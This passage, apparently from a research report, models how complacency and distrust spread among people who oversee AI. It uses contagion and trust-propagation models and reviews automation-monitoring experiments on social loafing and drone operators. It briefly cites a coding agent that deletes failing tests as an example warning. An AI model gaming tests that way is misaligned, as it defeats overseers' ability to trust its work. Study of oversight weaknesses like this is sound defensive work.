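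Let time be in average recovery periods, so that the recovery rate is 1. Let λ be the strength of infection between pairs, which is the same as R0 in the SIS model, and let μ be the strength of infection by groups. If the population is well mixed, both of the other people in a group of three are infected with probability i². The infected share then changes at the rate

di/dt = −i + λi(1 − i) + μi²(1 − i)

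One resting level is i = 0. To find any others, set the right-hand side to zero, divide by i and rearrange:

μi² + (λ − μ)i + (1 − λ) = 0

which has the solutions

i = [μ − λ ± √((μ − λ)² − 4μ(1 − λ))] / 2μ

With λ = 0.8 and μ = 2.5, the solutions are about 15% and 53%. At 10% infected, recoveries exceed new infections and the infected share falls to zero. At 20%, new infections exceed recoveries and the share rises to 53%. The lower solution is therefore a tipping point, and the infection can persist at the upper one.

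The gap between the tipping point and the lasting level widens as λ rises. These are the values for μ = 2.5:

| λ | Lasting level in the SIS model (μ = 0) | Starting level needed with μ = 2.5 | Lasting level above that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | none is enough | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 15% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 7% | 57% |
| 1.1 | 9% | anything above zero | 62% |

Suppose a large department starts with almost no complacency, and λ slowly rises because its reviewers work together more closely. Little happens until λ passes 1, when complacency jumps to about 60%. If the department then brings λ back down to 0.9, complacency falls only to 57%. Complacency collapses from 37% to zero only when λ drops below about 0.66. Between 0.66 and 1, the department's level of complacency depends on its past, which is called hysteresis.

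Three of the six predictions fail in this example. Prediction 3 fails because two infected people together are more likely to infect someone than their separate risks would imply. Prediction 2 fails because the infection can last when R0 is below 1 and its lasting level jumps. Prediction 6 fails because departments that start at 10% and 20% end up at 0% and 53%. Predictions 2 and 6 fail only if group reinforcement is strong enough. Iacopini and colleagues show that when μ is 1 or less, the threshold stays at λ = 1 and the level rises smoothly from zero, as in the SIS model.

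In the SIS model, complacency above the threshold returns to its old level after a single week of retraining. But in the example with λ = 0.8 and μ = 2.5, one week of retraining could end the problem if it reduced complacency from 53% to below 15%. Reducing it only to 20% would have no lasting effect.

In a team of six where any three members can form a group, the tipping point at these rates is two complacent people. With one complacent person, new cases appear at a rate of 0.8 per recovery period and recoveries at a rate of 1. With two, the rates are about 2.3 and 2. Complacency still dies out eventually by chance. If all six people start out complacent, this takes 6.2 recovery periods on average, compared with 3.7 without group reinforcement.

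Iacopini and colleagues also simulated the model on records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. With μ = 0.8, the results resembled the SIS model. With μ = 2, the outcome depended on the starting level over a range of λ in all four settings. Because these simulations used real contact records but no data on actual contagion, they are evidence that ordinary workplaces have enough group contact for tipping points, but not evidence about how strongly groups influence people.

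Reinforcement can also come from outside a person's own group. In *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026), people respond to how common a behaviour is in the whole population, and the behaviour can again rise and decline along different paths. A dashboard that shows every reviewer how quickly the department approves AI-written code could create this kind of reinforcement.

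### When simple contagion looks complex

Simple contagions can produce the jumps and tipping points that seem to require reinforcement, so there is still a case for the SIS model. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2020), in *Macroscopic patterns of interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, studied two SIS infections that help each other spread. They proved that in a well-mixed population, the curve for one of these infections is identical to that of a single complex contagion.

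Suppose that complacency spreads alongside a belief that later audits will catch any mistake. Complacent overseers who hold this belief talk more openly about skipping checks, and pass on complacency five times as fast as those who don't. If 10% of complacent overseers hold the belief, the average transmission rate is 1.4 times the basic rate (0.9 + 0.1 × 5). If the belief spreads to 60% of them, the average rises to 3.4 times. An analyst who tracks only complacency would see complacent people become more infectious on average as complacency grows, and would probably attribute this to social reinforcement, even though each contact carries an independent risk.

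Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young conclude that when a contagion in a workplace or school departs from simple dynamics, even perfect records of its cases cannot identify the mechanism. Knowing who is in contact with whom may not help. They simulated 10,000 people in close groups of twelve, each with nine other contacts, and compared how strongly cases clustered. Clustering distinguished a lone simple contagion from both interacting contagions and complex ones, but could not distinguish interacting contagions from complex ones.

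Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young's result is compatible with the assumption of independent contacts, but not with the plain SIS equation, in which β is constant. They recommend complex contagion as the working model because it includes simple contagion as a special case and doesn't require data on every other idea that might be spreading. A company could follow this advice to forecast complacency. To reduce complacency, it would still need to know the mechanism, since in the example above it could slow the spread by correcting the belief about audits.

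Differences between groups can create the same illusion. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) modelled groups of 20 people. Within each group, every additional case raised the risk by the same amount, but that amount differed between groups. When they pooled the groups, the risk seemed to jump once the number of cases passed a threshold, because most groups with few cases had slow transmission and most groups with many cases had fast transmission.

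The effect can be large. Suppose each complacent colleague adds an independent weekly risk of 2% in some teams and 8% in others. Suppose also that 90% of overseers with one complacent colleague are in the lower-risk teams, while 90% of those with five are in the higher-risk teams. The average weekly risk is then 2.6% for the first group and about 32% for the second. Five independent risks of 2.6% would come to only 12%, so the pooled data would appear to show strong reinforcement even though there is none. Pooling teams can therefore make simple contagion look complex, just as it made spontaneous complacency look contagious in the previous section.

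A mixture of simple contagions can look like a complex one. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated an SIS infection among 256 people in two communities, with a transmission probability of 1% per contact in one and 4% in the other. A single curve fitted to everyone had the S shape that researchers usually associate with complex contagion. To tell the two apart, they fitted models with one, two or more rules of infection and tested how well each predicted people whose records had not been used to fit it. The test favoured one rule when one complex rule had generated the data, and two when two simple rules had. So far the method has worked only on simulated infections, and nobody has yet identified a real contagion that looks complex for this reason. The method also requires repeated observations of every person and a map of their contacts, which a company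 would have to collect from many teams.

Shamsaddini and Rahimian use the order in which people change to distinguish complex contagions, which require several contacts, from simple ones, which require only one. Complex contagions tend to move through short loops of people who know each other, while simple contagions can jump across longer loops. Their program measures these loops. It usually classified simulated contagions on real contact networks correctly, except when the threshold was seven or more contacts and people rarely reached it. In their simulations people never change back, so a team could not rely on the method for complacency that comes and goes.

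Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues would ideally use experiments that reveal how transmission works within each group. Centola's experiment has this advantage over curves of total cases because he randomly assigned people to the two kinds of network, so differences between the people are unlikely to have caused the result.

### Which kind complacency and distrust might be

None of these studies involved people who oversee AI. A reasonable hypothesis is that distrust often spreads among them as a simple contagion and that deliberately skipping checks spreads as a complex one.

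Centola and Macy give a football score as an example of information that needs only one source. A specific warning about an AI system is similar. If an engineer reports that a coding agent deletes failing tests and links to an example, colleagues can confirm it themselves, so a second report adds little. A vaguer claim that the agent "can't be trusted" may need more sources because, as Centola and Macy point out, a story seems less likely to be invented when several people tell it. Distrust could therefore be a simple contagion when it comes with evidence and a complex one otherwise.

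Dropping a required check is riskiest for the first overseer who does it. Granovetter assumed that rioters are less likely to be arrested when there are more of them, and a reviewer may likewise expect less blame for skipping a check that half the team skips. Colleagues may also object to the first person who stops checking and then come to see it as normal once several have stopped (social proof). But an overseer who becomes complacent through inattention never decides to break a rule and doesn't need anyone's example, so this part of complacency belongs in the spontaneous rate.

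A training exercise could test whether skipping checks is a complex contagion. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of interacting contagions, suggests measuring social reinforcement as the extra effect of repeated exposures beyond what they would have if each acted independently. Every reviewer in the exercise could see two outputs approved without checks, with some seeing one colleague approve both and others seeing two colleagues approve one each. If skipping checks is a complex contagion, the reviewers who saw two colleagues should go on to check less of the AI's work than the others. In a second version, colleagues could instead warn about a fault that reviewers can verify, and the number of colleagues should then make little difference.

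## Control-room monitoring, where people check less because someone else is checking

Operators of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants supervised automated systems long before anyone supervised AI. Psychologists study this work with simulations in which a participant monitors an automated process while doing other tasks. Participants become complacent on their own and check even less when they believe somebody else is checking too, and neither effect requires contact with a complacent colleague.

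### Complacency in people who work alone

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

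Skitka measured how much less vigilant people are when they have an automated aid. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, she describes an experiment in which 80 students each responded to 100 events on a simulated flight display. Half had an aid that announced the events but failed to announce six. These students missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students with no aid missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

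The students with the aid thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They were therefore somewhat distrustful and complacent at the same time.

One explanation for complacency is learned carelessness, which *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes as a learning process that occurs when people work with highly reliable systems. Skipping a check saves effort immediately, and if the system is nearly always right, skipping rarely causes a visible problem. Suppose an engineer is supposed to review 40 AI-written changes a week, 1% of which contain a serious fault, but skips half of them. In 82% of weeks, the 20 skipped changes contain no serious fault (0.99 to the power of 20). The engineer lets one fault through every five weeks on average, and may not hear about it for months.

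If this explanation is right, the spontaneous rate, a, should rise while a system performs well and fall after a failure that people notice. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several displays at once, with automation that was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well at each level, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention fairly evenly, so they did not neglect the displays that were usually right. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

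The evidence for workload as a cause is more consistent. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which the main problem was failure to monitor. The most common reason for this failure was distraction by another task.

People also differ in how easily they become complacent, whereas the SIS model gives everyone the same rates. Gawron describes an experiment with 40 students in which those who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

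### A partner on the other side of a wall

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether people check less when they share the job. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed and controlled the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings and compare them with what the system reported. A participant who did nothing for five seconds lost the chance to check that diagnosis.

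The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with a partner. Those with a partner did the first two tasks by themselves but shared responsibility for monitoring. Partners met at the start, then sat at neighbouring desks with a wall between them and were told not to talk. They knew only the team's result counted. If one partner found an error, the other would not hear about it, but the trial would count as correctly checked for both.

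The session lasted about 48 minutes and had 144 monitoring trials. The automation never failed, although participants had heard that it was quite reliable but not perfect.

| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Two partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner made about 25% fewer full checks than people alone, a statistically significant difference. Counting a trial as checked if at least one partner checked it fully, pairs did not check significantly more trials than one person alone.

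The gap also widened during the session, as checking fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among those working alone, perhaps because those working alone became quicker at the tasks. Pairs clearly outperformed individuals in the first eight minutes, but most of that advantage then disappeared. The rise among people working alone is hard to reconcile with learned carelessness, since they too saw a system that was right 144 times in a row, although 48 minutes is a short time to learn a habit.

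The averages in Cymek and colleagues' study suggest that a second checker helped, since pairs left 19 trials unchecked, compared with 32 for a person alone. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 trials. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain of 25 trials. Cymek and colleagues conclude that reduced effort by each person can largely cancel the benefit of a second checker, but with so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the second person added nothing.

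Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. According to a theory by Karau and Williams that Cymek and colleagues cite, people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to help produce a result they value. Under the experiment's scoring rule, having a partner weakens that incentive. Every check by a person working alone adds to the score, but when a partner checks 78% of trials, only checks on the other 22% can add anything.

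This contradicts prediction 1, that nobody changes without contact with someone who has already changed. These participants checked less even though they could not see whether their partner was checking every trial or none. The effect required a partner, but it was not transmission. In the SISa model, it belongs in the spontaneous rate, which would be higher for people who share responsibility. Hiding reviewers' decisions from one another would not prevent it, since it occurred here even though partners saw none of each other's decisions.

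### How many people should check

Engineers often make machines safer by adding backup components. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail only one time in a hundred. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about guards at nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether this reasoning applies to people. According to Cymek and colleagues, Sagan calculated what would happen if each additional person lowered everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three would be more reliable than one person, but larger teams would become less reliable as they grew, and eventually less reliable than one person.

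The same pattern appears in an example where one person working alone catches 90% of faults, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90%). The team misses a fault only if every member misses it.

| People checking | Each person's catch rate | Team's catch rate | Team's catch rate without loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 94.5% | 99% |
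| 3 | 63% | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 93.5% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 36% | 89.3% | 99.999% |

The result depends heavily on how many faults one person catches alone and how much that rate drops when someone else is also checking. If a partner lowered each person's rate by 25%, as in the chemical-plant experiment, two people who would each catch 90% of faults alone would together catch 89%, while two who would each catch 78% alone would together catch 83%. A second overseer can add less when the first is already careful, so loafing can more easily outweigh the benefit. The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps loafing more as the team grows, which an experiment with pairs cannot confirm.

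In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn accepts that extra people can do harm. But he argues that Sagan's reasoning shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same applies to adding reviewers of AI output.

Partners in some teams can help each other openly, which might make up for loafing. Skitka and her colleagues tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, and used a flight display like the one in Skitka's earlier experiment. In a two-person crew, both students had to watch the display. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot also did multiplication problems. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments,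 which both students knew were always accurate.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (about 31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If each member of a pair had independently missed about 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six.

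Pairs may have done no better because of loafing, because the co-pilot had multiplication problems to solve, or because the events were hard for everyone to notice. Cymek and colleagues point out that the study cannot separate these explanations because it did not measure how much each person monitored the display.

### Telling people how well they did

Skitka also tried to reduce the errors through training. Students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

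The prospect of individual feedback has worked better against loafing. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had 46 participants work alone, with a partner, or with a partner while expecting feedback on their own monitoring. Those with a partner but no expected feedback checked significantly less than both other groups and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

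Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two larger tests of the same idea. When participants expected only the team's performance to count, those with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback after the session each performed about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person. So people can share a monitoring task without loafing if each expects to be held accountable for their own part.

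A team overseeing AI could apply this by planting known errors among the outputs and privately telling each reviewer how many they caught. Publishing everyone's results would also make people accountable, but it would be riskier if complacency spreads by copying, because reviewers would see how little some of their colleagues check.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on generative AI with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. It defines AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI-generated output, which excludes people who miss errors because their attention has drifted. Here too, participants with little accountability for monitoring the AI were more complacent and more likely to confirm false output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse.

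Le and Kunz also found that complacency did more to reduce people's willingness to oversee the AI's output when their tasks depended heavily on those of their teammates. Holding people accountable for the outcome of their work weakened the link between complacency and the tendency to act on AI errors. These findings concern how managers divide work and responsibility, so they do not show whether one employee's complacency makes a colleague complacent.

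### When a careful colleague makes others careless

In the chemical-plant experiment, a partner's actual behaviour could not affect anyone, because nobody saw it. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a later experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which people could see how well their partner performed. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person found that the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who did all the checking alone. This is the opposite of what contagion predicts, because the partner's vigilance led people to check less.

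*Lean back or lean in?* reports a similar effect when the first checker is a machine. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

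Students in both groups inspected almost all of each board without rushing. Those who checked after the robot seem to have looked just as much but paid less attention, so an ordinary record of checking would not have shown their complacency. An engineer can also scroll through every AI-written change and take in very little, so a team should count planted errors caught as well as changes reviewed. The students knew they were being observed. The researchers told Robohub that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and that they would need field tests with skilled workers to measure it.

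If people check less because a reliable partner makes their checks seem unnecessary, they should check more when their partner is unreliable. Psychologists call this extra effort social compensation. The scoring rule in the chemical-plant experiment would encourage it. With a partner who checks only 20% of trials, 80% of a person's own checks can add to the team's score. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, also start from the idea that people's effort depends on how reliable they think the other parts of the system are. But among people who monitor automation, there is much less evidence for compensation than for loafing. Compensation also differs from distrust of the AI system, because a person can check more to make up for a careless colleague without rejecting any more correct outputs.

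The SISa equation can represent loafing and compensation if β is negative, although a negative transmission rate makes no sense for a disease. A vigilant person still becomes complacent at the rate a + βi, but the rate now falls as more colleagues become complacent. Suppose that a is 0.1 a week, which is the rate when all of a person's colleagues are vigilant, and that γ is 0.2. The resting levels in a large department are:

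| Response to complacent colleagues | β | Complacent in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Copying them | 0.2 | 50% |
| None | 0 | 33% |
| Compensating for them | −0.1 | 27% |

When β is negative, complacency has no epidemic threshold, and existing complacency cannot produce more of it. The sign of β also changes the side effects of interventions such as retraining half of a department. If people copy each other, the retraining also protects the other half, who now have fewer complacent colleagues to copy. If people compensate for each other, the other half has a reason to relax, so the department loses part of the benefit.

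Both responses could occur in the same team. An overseer who sees a colleague approve a change unchecked might conclude that skipping checks is normal, or that someone else should check that change. If the two effects were equally strong, an analyst would estimate β as zero and wrongly conclude that colleagues do not influence each other.

None of these experiments measures the balance between copying and compensation, because none recorded how people respond when they see a partner skip checks. In the parallel-monitoring experiments, partners did not see each other's checks. In the chemical-products experiment, the visible partner was nearly perfect. Skitka's crews worked together on one display, but she recorded only the errors of the crew as a whole. The experiments are therefore good evidence that complacency can start without contagion, but not that contagion is absent.

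A variation on the chemical-plant experiment could test whether complacency is contagious. Every participant would share responsibility for monitoring with a partner, so loafing alone could not produce differences between groups. One group would see the partner check every diagnosis, another would see the partner check almost none, and a third would not see the partner's checking. Participants who see the careless partner should check least if complacency is contagious, and most if people compensate. The automation would have to work perfectly at first, because participants who saw the careless partner let a failure through would learn about the system as well as the partner.

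## Drone operators who tell each other how much they trust each drone

In most of the monitoring experiments, partners could not tell each other what they thought of the automation. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had pairs of people share their trust in two drones after every session, and modelled the effect on each person's trust. In their model, a person's trust falls if their partner is distrustful and rises if their partner is trusting. The experiment is much more relevant to distrust than to complacency, because the analysis used people's trust ratings, not how carefully they checked the drones' work.

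### Fifteen pairs and two drones

The 30 participants worked at separate computers and were told not to interact. Each of the 15 sessions covered ten locations, with four camera views of each. Participants had three seconds to decide whether any view contained a threat, and a drone highlighted a view if it detected a threat there. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The two drones were randomly split between the partners in every session.

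After each session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made, then rated their trust in that drone from 0 to 1. Next, they saw their partner's rating of the other drone, but not that drone's performance, and rated their own trust in it. Finally, they rated their trust in their partner as a judge of drones. Guo and colleagues use "direct experience" for what people learn by using a drone and "indirect experience" for what they learn from a partner's rating. Both partners had a reason to be honest, because their bonus depended on the pair's average accuracy.

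| | 90% drone | 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust before the first session | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average trust after the last session | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gap between partners before the first session | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gap between partners after the last session | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gap between people in different pairs after the last session | 0.11 | 0.22 |

People in different pairs came to agree more about the 90% drone, as we would expect if they were all learning how good it was. But partners agreed with each other significantly more than with people in other pairs, and Guo and colleagues conclude that trust had passed between them. Shared surroundings, a serious problem in the Framingham data, are an unlikely explanation here because partners never used the same drone in the same session, so they did not see the same mistakes.

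However, the partners probably agreed less than the gap between their ratings suggests. In every session, one of the two ratings of each drone came from somebody who had just seen the other on the screen. The instructions also told participants to update their trust "based on your interaction experience and the other player's rating", so some may have moved their rating towards their partner's because the experiment asked them to. Ratings that both partners gave later, without seeing each other's, would be better evidence that their attitudes had changed, as would a record of how often each partner followed the drone's advice.

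### How a partner's rating changes trust

Guo and colleagues call their model the trust inference and propagation (TIP) model. It gives each person a running total of positive experience, p, and negative experience, n, with each drone. Trust is the positive share of the total:

trust = p / (p + n)

The rule for direct experience comes from an earlier model of one person with one robot, which Guo and Yang (2020) described in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. If a drone gets a share r of its choices right in a session, p rises by s × r and n rises by f × (1 − r). The numbers s and f are how much successes and failures count for that person. With direct experience alone, trust eventually settles at

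sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at the drone's accuracy. If failures count twice as much as successes, it settles at 0.82 for the 90% drone and 0.43 for the 60% drone. These values are close to the final averages in the experiment, although partners' ratings also affected those averages, and s and f differed between participants.

A partner's rating adds experience in proportion to its distance from the person's own rating. If the partner's rating is lower, the negative total rises by

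gain × trust in the partner × (own trust − partner's rating)

If the partner's rating is higher, the positive total rises in the same way, possibly with a different gain.

Suppose an operator has 5 units of positive and 5 of negative experience with a drone, so their trust is 0.50. Their partner reports a trust of 0.3 in the drone, which is 0.2 lower. If the operator's trust in the partner is 0.8 and the gain is 2, the report adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 units of negative experience, and trust falls to 5/10.32, or about 0.484. Ten reports of 0.3 in a row would lower it to about 0.40. Guo and colleagues prove that people who never use the drone end up trusting it as much as their partner does.

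The same report has less effect on experienced operators. If the operator had 50 units of each kind, trust would fall only to 0.498, while the trust of a newcomer with half a unit of each would fall to 0.38. The SIS model has no equivalent effect of experience, because it assigns the same risk to every susceptible person with the same contacts.

One report is also hard to detect. The TIP model treats each rating as a random draw around the person's expected trust, and for someone with 5 units of each kind the standard deviation of that draw is 0.15. This is about ten times the effect of the report in the example. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted the model to each participant's whole series of ratings, and compared it with versions that used only one kind of experience. The typical errors, on the same scale from 0 to 1, were:

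| Experience in the model | 90% drone | 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Indirect only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Including the partner's ratings reduced the error by about a third for the 90% drone and a quarter for the 60% drone. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the full model has six adjustable numbers per person and drone, compared with four in the direct-only model. Predicting ratings the model has not seen is a fairer test. When Guo and colleagues fitted the full model to the first nine ratings, it predicted the last seven with errors of 0.052 and 0.077. But trust had become fairly stable by then, and they do not report how the direct-only model would have done on the same test.

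A model that used only direct experience fitted better than one that used only indirect experience, so participants seem to have relied mainly on what they saw for themselves. But they had unusually good information, because a screen showed them their drone's exact score after every ten locations. An engineer who approves AI-written code may not learn about its faults for months, so they might give colleagues' opinions more weight.

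### How this differs from an infection

When an infected person meets a susceptible one in the SIS model, only the susceptible person can change, whereas in the TIP model either person can. Suppose the partner in the example has 3 units of positive and 7 of negative experience, and hears the operator's rating of 0.50 in return. With the same gain and the same trust in each other, the partner's trust in the drone rises from 0.30 to about 0.32 while the operator's falls from 0.50 to 0.48. The pair's average barely changes, much as when people in a large network repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs. Distrust has spread to the operator without increasing overall. If trust works like this, prediction 4 is wrong for distrust, because recovery from distrust depends on colleagues.

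Contact could still increase distrust if people react more strongly to bad reports than to good ones. The TIP model allows for this by using a separate gain for each kind of report. Guo and colleagues estimated both gains for every participant but did not say which tended to be larger.

A report that matches a person's own view changes nothing, so two colleagues who both rate a system 0.3 will not lower each other's trust to 0.1. A partner's lower rating can push a person's trust below that rating only if the person has very little experience of the system. With the example's gain and trust in the partner, a rating of 0.3 does this only to someone with less than about half a unit of total experience. In practice, learning that a colleague independently reached the same opinion might make someone surer of it and harder to persuade later. The rule leaves this out because a matching report adds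 no experience of either kind.

Direct experience limits how much overseers can influence each other's trust. Suppose two overseers use a system that is right 90% of the time. One counts successes and failures equally, and the other counts failures three times as much. Without contact, their trust would settle at 0.90 and 0.75. If each hears the other's rating once for every session of their own, and we keep the earlier values of 2 for the gain and 0.8 for their trust in each other, their trust in the system settles at about 0.82 and 0.77. If they hear half as many ratings, it settles at about 0.84 and 0.76.

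Less contact therefore makes one overseer more trusting and the other less trusting. There is no threshold below which distrust disappears, so prediction 2 fails. Prediction 1 also fails, because both people's trust would change if they worked alone. Direct experience acts like the spontaneous rate, a, except that it can raise or lower trust depending on how well the system performs.

Prediction 6, that the long-run level does not depend on the starting level, holds in the TIP model. Guo and colleagues prove that both partners' trust settles at a single pair of values if the machine's accuracy and their trust in each other stay constant. By contrast, Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members talk, take turns and have their own experience of the automation. They found that members' trust did not converge over time and that small early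 differences could lead to very different endpoints. They report that this is consistent with data from people, and note that studies which assume convergence typically last only hours or days.

One possible cause of such divergence is that an overseer who distrusts an AI system may stop using it, and would then have no direct experience to correct a judgement that was too harsh. Two overseers who began with slightly different opinions could end up far apart because one kept using the system and the other stopped. The drone experiment could not have revealed this effect, because participants had to keep working with whichever drone they received, so even those who distrusted it continued to see it succeed.

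### Friends and strangers

The TIP rule multiplies the effect of a report by trust in the person who gives it, so opinions should pass more easily between people who trust each other. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested whether opinions pass more easily between people who know each other. Its 64 participants worked in pairs of friends or strangers, looking for threats over 15 sessions with two drones of different reliability. Trust in the drones spread between partners in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much trust in the drones spread.

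This is surprising if the rule is right, but a difference would have been hard to detect. In the earlier example, where trust in the partner was 0.8, ten reports of 0.3 lowered the operator's trust in the drone to about 0.40. If trust in the partner were 0.6, the same reports would lower trust in the drone to about 0.42. With 32 pairs, an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. People may also trust a friend in general without thinking them a better judge of drones. Either way, the result gives no reason to assume that distrust of an AI system will spread faster in a close-knit team than among colleagues who hardly know each other.

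### When people choose whether to speak

The transmission rate, β, depends on how often people make contact and how much each contact affects them. The drone experiment provides evidence only about the effect of each contact, because everyone had to share a rating after every session. At work, people choose what to mention, and someone whose AI system has just failed may have more to say than someone whose system worked as usual.

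One-sided reporting could make distrust spread even if people respond equally to good and bad opinions. Suppose an overseer counts successes and failures equally and uses a system that is right 90% of the time. Working alone, they would have a trust of 0.90. But a colleague who no longer uses the system repeats a rating of 0.3 after every session, and nobody else gives an opinion. With the same gain of 2 and a trust in the colleague of 0.8, the overseer's trust settles at about 0.60, halfway between 0.90 and the colleague's rating.

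The effect would shrink if the overseer began to doubt the colleague's judgement. If the overseer's trust in the colleague were 0.2, the overseer would settle at about 0.76. Participants in the experiment could adjust in this way because they rated their partner again after every session. The SIS model does not include this adjustment, because its transmission rate stays the same however often an infected person turns out to be wrong.

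The partners also exchanged ratings without giving reasons. A rating of 0.3 might reflect one disastrous mistake or many small ones, and the person who receives it cannot check which. A warning about a specific fault that colleagues can verify would probably affect them more than a rating alone.

Each operator in this experiment had only one colleague, so the results cannot show how people respond when several colleagues agree. If we apply the TIP rule to two colleagues in turn, the first rating of 0.3 lowers the operator's trust from 0.500 to 0.484 and the second lowers it to 0.471. The second rating has slightly less effect than the first, as in a simple contagion. But people might respond much more strongly to two colleagues who agree than to one. Research on trust in machines often covers only two parties. For example, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) presents a model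 of trust between two agents that does not cover larger groups or the spread of distrust through reputation.

A larger version of the experiment could show some participants a low rating of a drone from one teammate and others the same low rating from three. If the researchers planted these ratings, as other experiments have planted expressions of distrust, they would know that the ratings caused any change in the participants' trust. They could ask participants to rate the drone again the next day to see whether the change lasted.

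### When distrust spreads from one machine to another

Automation researchers also use "contagion" for an effect within one person. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, use it to describe operators losing trust in reliable drones because another drone has made errors. An operator with system-wide trust judges all the drones together, while one with component-specific trust judges each drone by its own record.

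*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) found evidence of system-wide trust. Its 36 participants steered a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability.

Later results are mixed. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues, in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six simulated missions with four drones each. One drone made an error in four of the missions, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. Their experience may have helped them tell the drones apart, but thirteen people are too few to rule out a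 modest drop. The error was also mild, since the faulty drone only lagged behind its formation and then corrected itself.

People may differ in how their trust in one machine affects their trust in another. According to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), Chung and Yang found that some people's trust in one machine moved towards their trust in another, some people's moved away from it, and some showed no bias. Moving towards it was more common than moving away. Good impressions can also spread when bad ones do not. In an experiment by Tapus and colleagues, accurate advice from one robot raised people's trust in a second robot that carried out the work, but inaccurate advice did not lower it.

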